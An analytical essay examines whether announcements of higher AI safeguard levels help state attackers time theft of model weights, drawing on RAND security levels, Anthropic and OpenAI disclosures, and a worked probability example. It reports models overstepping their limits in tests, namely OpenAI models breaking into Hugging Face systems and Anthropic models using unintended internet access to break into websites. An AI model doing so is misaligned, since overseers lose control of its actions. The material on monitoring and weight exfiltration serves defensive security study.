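# Do public announcements of higher AI safeguards tell state attackers which model to steal?

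## Capability thresholds, model weights and the attackers in question

Developers of the most advanced AI systems test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Several developers, including the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, have published policies that tie stronger protections to higher levels of such ability. When a model reaches one of those levels, the company often tells the public. An activation announcement is a public statement that a model has reached, or may have reached, a dangerous level of ability, or that its developer now guards it more strictly. One worry is that these announcements help foreign intelligence services decide which model to steal, and when. The leading case dates from May 2025, when Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called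 ASL-3.

### What a thief would take

A large language model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about how to protect them. It argued for concentrating on weights largely because training a model costs far more than running one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but this is a small piece of information that many employees know and that it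 may be possible to work out from the weights.

Theft matters for safety because many of a developer's protections sit outside the weights. The developer can filter requests, monitor use and close accounts on its own servers, but a stolen copy runs on someone else's. The model's trained refusals of dangerous requests are stored in the weights, but further training can probably remove them easily, as Anthropic warned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A stolen copy also can't be recalled. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly (the models came from Meta and the French company Mistral).

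Someone who misuses a model through the ordinary product has a harder time than someone who has stolen its weights. That person must find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, and the developer can detect it, patch it and close the account. In distillation, a rival sends a model many questions and trains a separate model on the answers. The rival doesn't need to break in, but has to pay for a training run and ends up with an imitation. RAND lists distillation among 38 methods of attack, in a group of AI-specific methods whose feasibility its experts agreed was very uncertain. Product misuse and distillation also require access to a model's answers, which for most outsiders means waiting for a release, while a thief can take a model that hasn't been released.

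### How a threshold triggers a safeguard level

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance as requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this idea in 2023. The version in force in May 2025 paired each threshold with one or more AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. These safeguard levels are sets of protections numbered upward from ASL-2, which was then the baseline for all Anthropic models.

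Two of the thresholds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It then required ASL-3 protections against both misuse and theft. A model reached the upper one, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4, which the company had not yet specified. The other two thresholds concerned AI research. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic required ASL-3 security. One that could dramatically speed up AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to protect the weights from states.

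Anthropic fully tested a model if it was notably more capable than the last one fully tested, measured by a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated refinements. Testers used versions without the safety training, because a jailbreak or theft might give someone an unguarded model. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the capability threshold. If they couldn't show that it was, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

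Under the last rule, the developer applies a higher safeguard level before it knows whether the model needs it, which can be called precautionary activation. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, applying the ASL-3 standard before it had determined whether the model required it. The ASL-3 label therefore shows only that the developer could not rule out that the model is dangerous.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follows a similar logic with two named levels. In the version of April 2025, High covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers abilities that could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, a Critical one during development as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the exact test for cybersecurity, which a model can meet in either of two ways:

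- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it designated its first Critical model, Astra, that September. OpenAI's label describes an ability in a stated field, while Anthropic's ASL label describes a package of protections, from which an outside reader has to infer the ability.

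### Protections that users notice and protections they do not

Deployment safeguards limit what people can do with a model through the developer's products. Users encounter them when a filter blocks an answer or a safety check interrupts their work. OpenAI warned Astra's future users that these checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, sometimes in tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

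Security safeguards protect a model's weights from theft, and customers see almost nothing of them. In October 2024, Anthropic published an outline of its planned ASL-3 controls, which included requiring more than one person's approval for access to the weights, allowing only approved software on staff computers, planting fake weights as bait for intruders and sweeping its offices for listening devices. A company can tighten this kind of security without making it public, but it can hardly hide a new filter from the people whose requests it blocks.

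A threshold can require better security without requiring stronger deployment safeguards. Under the May 2025 policy, this was true of the lower AI-research threshold, so a model could cross it without any change that customers would notice.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced this scheme with version 3 of its policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The higher safeguard levels had also come to seem unachievable for one company alone. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary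 to the spirit of the policy.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to do alone. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress, and periodic risk reports that cover its models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the security of model weights. Anthropic still uses the ASL labels for protections already in place. For future models, it now asks what argument about risk a developer should be able to make, and which attackers that argument has to cover, instead of setting a fixed list of controls.

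The company has revised the text several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still in use when Zinner (2026) discussed it in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* on 12 November. No single model has to meet its threshold for automated research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely to follow.

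Anthropic reported in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, which the filing did not identify. A day earlier, Zinner notes, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

### RAND's five security levels

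RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the resources and skills behind them. It then defined a security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5, based on the protection a system needs against those attacks.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An average technology company with commonplace security |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Roughly Anthropic's ASL-2 |
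| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Roughly Anthropic's ASL-3 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies | Anthropic's recommendation to the industry for its more severe thresholds |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | "Currently not possible", in RAND's judgement of 2024 |

The comparisons with ASL-2 and ASL-3 are approximate because they are inferred from the attackers Anthropic named, and neither organisation made them itself. Anthropic meant ASL-3 security to hold against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted attacks. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new methods of attack or through a recruited insider, and about ten non-state groups of comparable strength. In May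 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have standing access to the systems that handle weights or can request access.

Anthropic left such states out of the group its defences were designed to stop because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. This is plausible for the weapons threshold, since a state with its own weapons experts gains little from help pitched at undergraduates. But this reasoning doesn't cover the other uses a state might have for the weights, such as catching up in AI or running a strong model for espionage with no foreign company watching.

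Anthropic's roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, is the latest detailed account of a developer's security, but it gives no RAND level. The company aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that networks isolated from the outside were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in them soon, although it had prioritized other work over the matching physical security. This suggests that Anthropic is near SL3 and improving, but has not yet reached SL4. OpenAI described isolation, network controls and wider monitoring around Astra's training, also without giving a RAND level.

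The gap matters more since the rewrite. In May 2025 Anthropic required security against state-level thieves for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Version 3.4 instead lists protection of that strength ("roughly in line with RAND SL4") among its recommendations to the industry for automated research. Anthropic's own plan for that stage is to pursue ambitious security research, closely log and analyze its internal AI work, and test its models and safeguards. Anthropic can therefore now announce that it has reached its most serious research threshold without having security that would keep out a determined state.

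### State attackers

A state attacker is an intelligence service, or a group working for one, that commits substantial resources to targeting a particular developer. A government hacking team that scans the internet for any unpatched server does not qualify, because it has not chosen its victim. RAND describes the best-resourced state operations as infrequent even for the most advanced states, and says they use dedicated teams that tailor their research to one organisation. The tools are often reusable, so an additional theft costs such a service much less than developing the attack from nothing.

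It is hard to know how often these operations succeed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that, and the experts disagreed more about the most capable attackers than about ordinary criminals. Still, RAND found that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them, so an attacker can be inside a network long before taking anything. Taking the weights is easier to notice, because a leading model's weights run to terabytes and defenders can watch for so large a transfer.

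An attacker with hidden access to a developer's network might wait for a particular generation of model, because stealing a model may lead the defenders to discover the access and close it. Models also differ greatly in value, so an intelligence service that can count on only one successful theft has reason to save it for a model that can do what earlier ones could not.

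## The argument that an announcement marks the model worth stealing

An intelligence service that saves its access for the right model still has to recognise that model. Developers release several models a year, and outsiders may find it hard to judge whether a new one can do something its predecessors could not. An activation announcement might help them choose, since it rests on the developer's own knowledge of the model. The argument that this makes theft more harmful has five premises:

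1. The attacker can make only a few serious attempts to steal weights.
2. It does not know in advance which generation of model is worth an attempt.
3. An activation announcement changes its beliefs about this, over and above everything else it can find out.
4. The change in belief affects when it attacks, or how much effort it commits.
5. The stronger security that comes with the announcement does not cancel the effect, because the developer could have made the same improvement quietly.

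If all five hold, announcing an upgrade increases the expected harm from theft. Developers may still be right to announce it, because the public may gain more than it loses.

Nobody seems to have made this whole argument about AI developers in print. The closest is Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, a copy of an article that The Verge ran in April 2026, after outsiders had gained access to an Anthropic model called Mythos. The writer thought Anthropic had partly brought this on itself by promoting Mythos as too dangerous for public release, which made the model "an obvious target". But the complaint was about hackers in general, not states choosing when to steal weights. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the writer judged that the incentives to steal Anthropic's weights had just risen significantly, because one private company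 now held so powerful a model. That reason concerns what a thief could gain from the model's abilities, whereas an announcement can only affect whether the thief knows about them.

### How many attempts an attacker has

An attacker has few attempts only if each one uses up something it can't easily replace. That limit is central to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Chinese intelligence officers in the story think they can steal a leading American company's model weights perhaps only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must either take the current model or wait for a better one, at the risk that the company's defences will by then be too strong. They wait and steal the next model in February 2027, while Russia waits too long and fails.

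The scenario shows that the reasoning is coherent, but it isn't evidence that any government follows it. The theft in the scenario also doesn't depend on an announcement. The company keeps the stolen model from the public, but China has had spies inside the company for years, and they know what the model can do.

Real attackers may have more than one chance. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Chinese rules oblige any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report software flaws to the government. Nevo therefore expects the government to hold dozens or hundreds of flaws that nobody has made public, so it can replace one that defenders discover. Attackers can also stay hidden for a long time. The Russian group that broke into the software company SolarWinds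 planted backdoors in 18,000 organisations, picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, and had about 14 months inside before anyone caught it. Attackers may also get the weights through insiders. If 50 employees can read the weights, and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them, the chance that nobody leaks them is only a little over a third.

These examples mostly concern gaining access. Copying the weights out is a separate step, and attackers probably get fewer chances to do it. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder with deep access would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. An attacker detected while copying may lose both the weights and its access.

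The argument is strongest for a middle range of security, where a state can break in but not at will. With weaker security, the state could take every generation without choosing, and if it couldn't break in at all, knowing which model to take wouldn't help. Leading developers may be near the lower end of this range. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third security level. If skilled government hackers can get past such defences and return after a first theft, an announcement matters less than the argument implies.

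### Whether an outsider can tell which model matters

Advice about timing is useful to an attacker only if models differ greatly in value and the attacker can't already rank them. How much they differ depends on what the attacker wants. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation soon makes a stolen model obsolete. Nevo thought this was a fair point about economic competition between countries, although a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would have been. Obsolescence matters much less if the thief wants to do something terrible with the model, because a model that can help with that stays dangerous even after better ones are released.

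A state that wants one particular ability, such as running cyberattacks without human help, has good reason to wait for the first model that has it. Capability thresholds describe abilities of this kind. But a state that mainly wants to catch up in AI gains something from stealing any generation of models, and waiting slows it down.

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can measure many of its abilities for themselves. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that since at least late 2024, six Chinese companies had sent millions of requests to American models, including versions of Claude and GPT, probably with their government's awareness. The companies' purpose was distillation, but anyone with this much access can also learn what a model does well.

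Outsiders' tests may not show whether a model has reached a threshold, because the developer's filters can block the dangerous answers that would reveal it. The developer can test a version without those filters, so an announcement based on the results could give attackers new information even about a model that outsiders have used for months.

Outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally. China has strong incentives to steal these models, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*. An announcement about an unreleased model could reveal that it exists and what it can do. A state with an informant inside the company may already know both.

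### Why observers learn from stronger security

Raising security is expensive and inconvenient, so an observer who sees a company do it can infer that the company has something worth protecting, even if the company never explains its reasons.

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices, which helps to separate what a company tells people from what they can work out. According to *Robert Jervis* (Snyder, 2000), an actor can signal its intentions with little effort, so it can also send misleading signals. Indices are evidence of how the actor will behave that is hard to fake, either because faking it would take too much effort or because it is too closely tied to what the actor is.

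An activation announcement combines signal and index. Its wording is a deliberate signal to customers, governments and the public. AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models sound powerful, so a sceptical analyst might discount the words. The upgrade itself is closer to an index. Anthropic's upgrade of May 2025 involved more than 100 security controls, along with filters that used extra computing power and occasionally interfered with legitimate requests. A company is unlikely to do all this merely to impress people. Thieves can draw conclusions from the upgrade even though it isn't meant to inform them, and could do so without an announcement if they noticed it some other way.

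The cost of a model's protections alone doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Besides responding to the abilities of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wanted to develop and refine its protections before it needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the work as preparation for models in the near future, which Anthropic thought increasingly likely to reach the threshold. The expense therefore didn't prove that Opus 4 was dangerous, and a patient thief might have concluded that a later model would be the one worth stealing.

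Armed forces have long worried about this kind of inference. In American military doctrine, "operations security" means keeping an adversary from piecing together plans and abilities from what it can observe, and an "indicator" is any visible action or public information that helps the adversary do so. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operations Security* (2016) lists "unusual or visible security" around a development project as an indicator, because it highlights the project's significance. *OPSEC Indicators*, an earlier American military text, has almost the same entry, and both also list conspicuous guarding of special munitions.

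The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain why a change in protection attracts attention. Analysts learn how an organisation normally behaves and look for departures from it, which the Joint Chiefs call "contrasts". These are the most reliable means of detection because they depend on changes to an established pattern. They are also simpler to use than other clues, because an analyst only has to recognise a contrast, not understand it. A single contrast may not reveal what is happening, but it can lead an intelligence service to watch the activity more closely. Protective measures can also create contrasts. Camouflaging a facility that previously stood in the open may suggest that an attack is coming, and even the arrival of a team that checks for such giveaways is an indicator.

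By this reasoning, an AI developer's first move to a higher safeguard level should attract more attention than its fifth. The doctrine makes a similar point about radio traffic, where a sudden burst or sudden silence stands out unless the adversary is used to such changes. The doctrine is advice to planners, so it shows that military professionals take the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure how often an adversary has found a target this way.

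### What an attacker should believe after an announcement

A simple example shows how much an announcement could matter. Suppose a developer will produce three generations of model. One of them, the decisive model, is worth 100 to a thief, and the other two are worth 10 each. If the thief doesn't know which one is decisive, stealing one at random is worth (100 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 40 on average.

Now suppose the developer makes an activation announcement for 90% of decisive models and 20% of ordinary ones. Out of 300 models, 100 would be decisive and 200 ordinary, so the developer would announce 90 decisive models and 40 ordinary ones, or 130 in all. The chance that an announced model is decisive is then 90/130, or 69%, up from 33% before the announcement. Stealing it is worth 72 on average.

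This effect is weaker if the developer applies stronger safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger, because it may then make announcements for 80% of ordinary models as well. It would announce safeguards for 90 decisive models and 160 ordinary ones. An announced model would have only a 36% chance of being decisive, and stealing it would be worth 42, barely more than stealing a model at random.

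The attacker also learns from the absence of an announcement. In the first case, 170 of the 300 models have no announcement, and only 10 of those are decisive. Each of the 170 therefore has a 6% chance of being decisive, and an attacker that can wait should leave it alone. With frequent precautionary announcements, the chance is 20%.

| | Announcements for 20% of ordinary models | Announcements for 80% of ordinary models |
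|---|---|---|
| Chance that an announced model is decisive | 69% | 36% |
| Average value of stealing it | 72 | 42 |
| Chance that an unannounced model is decisive | 6% | 20% |
| Average value of stealing it | 15 | 28 |
| Value of a single attempt to an attacker that waits | 78 | 44 |

The last row assumes that the attacker has one attempt and loses nothing by waiting. Its best plan is to steal the first model that comes with an announcement, or the third model if neither of the first two does. When announcements are rare for ordinary models, the attacker gets the decisive model 90% of the time if that model comes first. This falls to 72% if the decisive model comes second, because a false alarm on the first model would use up the only attempt, and to 64% if it comes third. The average is 75%, compared with 33% for an attacker that chooses at random. When precautionary announcements are frequent,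 the same plan works only 37% of the time.

The attacker gains only because it can choose which model to steal. Across all 300 models, announced and unannounced, the average value is still 40. A state that would steal every model it could reach, or had already committed to a date for the theft, would gain nothing from the announcements.

### What the attacker already knows, and whether it can act

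The example assumes that the attacker has no evidence besides the announcement. Before the announcement, the odds that a given model is decisive are 1 to 2. An announcement is 4.5 times as likely for a decisive model as for an ordinary one (90% against 20%), so it multiplies those odds by 4.5, giving 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If spies have already made the attacker 90% sure that the model is decisive, the odds start at 9 to 1 and rise to about 40 to 1, or 98%, and the value of the theft rises only from 91 to 98.

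Even this overstates the gain if the spies have read the test results on which the developer based its announcement, because the attacker would be counting the same evidence twice. The argument depends on how much new information the attacker gets from the announcement. A state without good sources inside the company is likely to learn the most, but it may also be less able to carry out the theft.

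The attacker must then be able to act on what it has learned. If it needs a year to recruit an insider, an announcement on the day of release may come too late for that model, though it could still lead the state to invest more in reaching the next one. An attacker that is already inside can respond within days. The example also leaves out the risk that, while the attacker waits, the developer will improve its security or find the intruder by chance. The higher this risk, the more sense it makes to take an ordinary model now.

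A government might also interpret the announcement differently than the arithmetic suggests. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases and organisational interests influence which indicators people find credible when judging an adversary's intentions. Political leaders and intelligence services can therefore disagree about which signs to trust. Yarhi-Milo writes about states' intentions, but the same could happen with a model's abilities. Analysts might treat an announcement as important while the leaders who must approve the operation dismiss it as advertising.

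### Why the comparison is with a quiet upgrade

Better security may make the model safer after the announcement than it was before, as a developer might reply, but this doesn't answer the argument. The developer could have improved security without telling anyone, so the fair comparison is between an announced upgrade and a quiet one.

Suppose an attempt to steal the decisive model succeeds 60% of the time under the old security and 20% under the new. The attacker has one attempt, and waits for an announcement if it expects one.

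- With no upgrade and no announcement, the attacker picks the decisive model a third of the time and succeeds in 60% of those cases. The chance of losing the decisive model is 20%.
- With a quiet upgrade, it still picks the decisive model a third of the time, but succeeds in only 20% of those cases. The chance of loss is 7%.
- With an announced upgrade, it picks the decisive model 75% of the time and again succeeds in 20% of those cases. The chance of loss is 15%.

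The announcement more than doubled the risk compared with a quiet upgrade, adding about 8 percentage points. Someone who compares only the risk before and after the announcement may miss this, because it fell from 20% to 15%. The added expected harm is the added risk multiplied by the harm from losing the decisive model. If the developer also makes announcements for 80% of ordinary models, the attacker picks the decisive one only 37% of the time, and the added risk falls to less than one percentage point.

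This comparison assumes that a quiet upgrade would give the same protection, which could be false if visible security deters attackers. It also assumes that the developer can keep the upgrade quiet, which is hardly possible if it includes a new filter. Without an announcement, outsiders would then see an unexplained change and try to interpret it. They may guess correctly, in which case an announcement does less harm than the example suggests.

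The argument also assumes that the developer would upgrade without publicity. A company under commercial pressure might put off expensive security work if it hadn't publicly promised to do it, or if outsiders couldn't tell whether it had done the work. The alternative to an announced upgrade would then be no upgrade, and on the example's figures, the announced upgrade would lower the chance of losing the decisive model from 20% to 15%.

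## What four announcements told an outsider

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made four announcements, which concerned Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's Astra, an Anthropic model known only as Model 2, and a training run that Anthropic had postponed. A foreign intelligence service reading them would want to know which model to steal, what it is worth, how well the company guards it and how long the opportunity will last. Some of this was already public in each case, so an announcement can have made theft more likely only through what it added to the other evidence available.

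### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, and applied ASL-3 only to Opus 4. Anthropic explained why in an accompanying report. Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Sonnet 4 had improved less and was not close to the threshold for ASL-3.

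The report also described Anthropic's defences. An employee who needed access to the weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission was temporary. Changes to the code repositories that held weights needed a cryptographic signature, and Claude helped review the routine ones. Companies that hosted Anthropic's models had to apply equivalent controls. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of the staff, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% that the ASL-3 standard had anticipated. An attacker could also learn that the limits on outgoing data were preliminary and that the company was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

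ASL-3's exclusion of state attackers, which looks like an invitation to them, came from the company's published policy. Only the exclusion of sophisticated insiders dated from that month. The controls can still hinder a state, because an employee whom a foreign service has recruited needs a colleague's approval to reach the weights.

Other parts of the announcement were predictable too. Anthropic had published its planned ASL-3 controls in October 2024, and when it launched Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 it warned that the next models might need them. An intelligence service that followed Anthropic closely would have expected the company's next top model to carry the ASL-3 label. Without the announcement, it would not have known that the controls were running, how many people worked on them or which parts were still provisional.

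The announcement added much less to what outsiders knew about the model's value. Anthropic released Opus 4 the same day, so anyone could start measuring its general abilities. Opus 4 also cost five times as much per token as Sonnet 4, so outsiders could rank the two new models by price alone. The label could add information only about abilities that the filters kept customers from testing, mainly knowledge of biological weapons.

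But the activation was precautionary, and Anthropic said it might lift the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. As the example with three generations of model showed, a label changes an attacker's beliefs only a little if the company also applies it to doubtful cases. Even a definite finding that Opus 4 needed the protections would have been of limited use to a state whose weapons specialists don't need undergraduate-level help. Scores on such tests may well rise with general ability, so the label could be a rough guide to the strongest model, but benchmarks and prices were a better guide and were available the same day.

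Anthropic withheld the weapons scenarios it had prioritised, to avoid encouraging attempts at misuse. It expressed no similar concern about theft. It described some security controls only briefly, saying that it lacked space and that professionals already knew the methods.

### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI disclosed far more about Astra, even before releasing it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. The tests behind this conclusion were only a few days old. OpenAI said it published the news because the public and the security community should know about a possible shift in what AI could do.

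This rating was more useful to a state attacker than the ASL-3 label. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, which is the work government hacking units do.

The same post described defences that OpenAI was still introducing: isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network access, and stronger protection and encryption for model weights. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, so an attacker could learn from the post that people outside the company would soon be working with it.

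OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. By then some of Astra's training and testing met the strictest requirements, but a significant number of jobs remained on hold until engineers had moved them to the new environments. The company was removing potentially vulnerable shared services and reducing standing access rights. It also disclosed that its monitoring aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and otherwise were expected to pause the activity.

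A thief could conclude that the old arrangements had weaknesses that would soon disappear. OpenAI limited the danger by pausing the jobs that fell short. But stored weights can be stolen even when nothing is running, and OpenAI said only that it was improving their protection.

Most of the new controls, including the monitoring, were meant to contain OpenAI's own models rather than to prevent theft. Other OpenAI models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Such controls can also hinder a thief, since it is hard to send terabytes of data out of a computer that can't reach the internet. But the published response times describe how quickly OpenAI reacts to a misbehaving model, so an outsider can learn little from them about how quickly it would notice an intruder copying files.

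The opening also lasted only a few weeks. An intelligence service already inside OpenAI's network could have used it, but one that still had to recruit an employee or find a way in could hardly have done so in time.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and published evidence for it. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During this test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

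These results are harder to dismiss as advertising than the rating alone, and they describe the abilities a hostile intelligence service would want. OpenAI also disclosed that it had held back large training runs for future versions of Astra and had restarted a large run on 28 August. A patient attacker therefore had reason to expect a better model and to save its one attempt for that.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first post. Even without the posts, a competent analyst could have guessed before then that a more dangerous model was in development. The Hugging Face incident had shown what OpenAI's models could do, and the company had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, as High in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that OpenAI staff had said at the Black Hat security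 conference, earlier in the week of 7 August, that the company was slowing its testing while it upgraded security. OpenAI's posts added the model's name, its rating, test results and an account of which protections were not ready.

### Model 2, August 2026

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report describes the company's models as of 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) led with the news that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called it Model 2, so outsiders had no useful name to search for.

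According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for work such as coding. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one. A model in heavy daily use probably has to be loaded on many machines, so an intruder would have more places to look for its weights than for those of an archived experiment.

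*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the scores. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. The gap was much wider on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

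Going by these numbers, a thief that wanted a good general model could wait a month or so for something equivalent. But one that wanted help with AI research would see that Model 2 stood out, and that the newest model on the market was weaker on this test than its predecessor. Outsiders had no access to Model 2, so they couldn't have made that comparison without the report.

The report also gave attackers a reason not to steal Model 2. Anthropic wrote that the model was not as large a leap as the one it had seen between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An intelligence service that had only one attempt and was waiting for a decisive model might have passed over this one. A disclosure can lower an attacker's estimate of a model as well as raise it, and the attacker may have little other information about an unreleased model.

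Anthropic was candid about lapses in its monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on what the company's report means for cybersecurity, points out a gap in its misuse filters that went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz points to a test in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites on three occasions. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Neither failure involved stored weights, and the company had announced the three break-ins on 30 July. But an intelligence service that hopes to stay inside a network for months would be interested in how long a company takes to notice failures.

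The report gave less information about timing. It described the situation a month before its publication, and Anthropic did not say when it would stop using Model 2. Model 2's lead was unlikely to last long. Anthropic soon afterwards released Claude Mythos 5.1, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's cybersecurity tests, although that comparison does not show whether Mythos 5.1 overtook Model 2.

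Before August, outsiders could assume that Anthropic had stronger models than it sold, since every developer tests a model before releasing it. They could also read about its defences in an appendix on the security of model weights in its first risk report, from February. In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that one particular model existed, how it ranked among the others, and that the company relied on it.

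### A postponed training run, November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay about slowing AI development (Amodei, 2026). It proposed five principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, which means how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had at the time.

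Amodei did not name the model or claim any abilities for it, but "the next one" was clear enough for an attacker to identify it. He also estimated in the essay that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A stolen model could save a Chinese service roughly that much time in reaching the same general ability, though China's own developers could make the same estimate by comparing published models.

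The essay revealed more about defences. A company that delays its most important project to improve security shows that it considers its current security inadequate for that project. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reported that as part of this work Anthropic was replacing other companies' software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal. This suggests that Anthropic worried about attackers getting in through its suppliers, but that worry was already public, because the company had listed that route among six in May 2025.

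The postponed model's weights did not exist yet, so nobody could steal them, and the delay means the model will be better protected from the start than it would have been in November. The essay could do more harm to Anthropic's existing models, which presumably shared much of the same infrastructure. An intelligence service with hidden access to that infrastructure could infer that theft would become harder around January, and might take an existing model instead of waiting. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, so the date was not firm.

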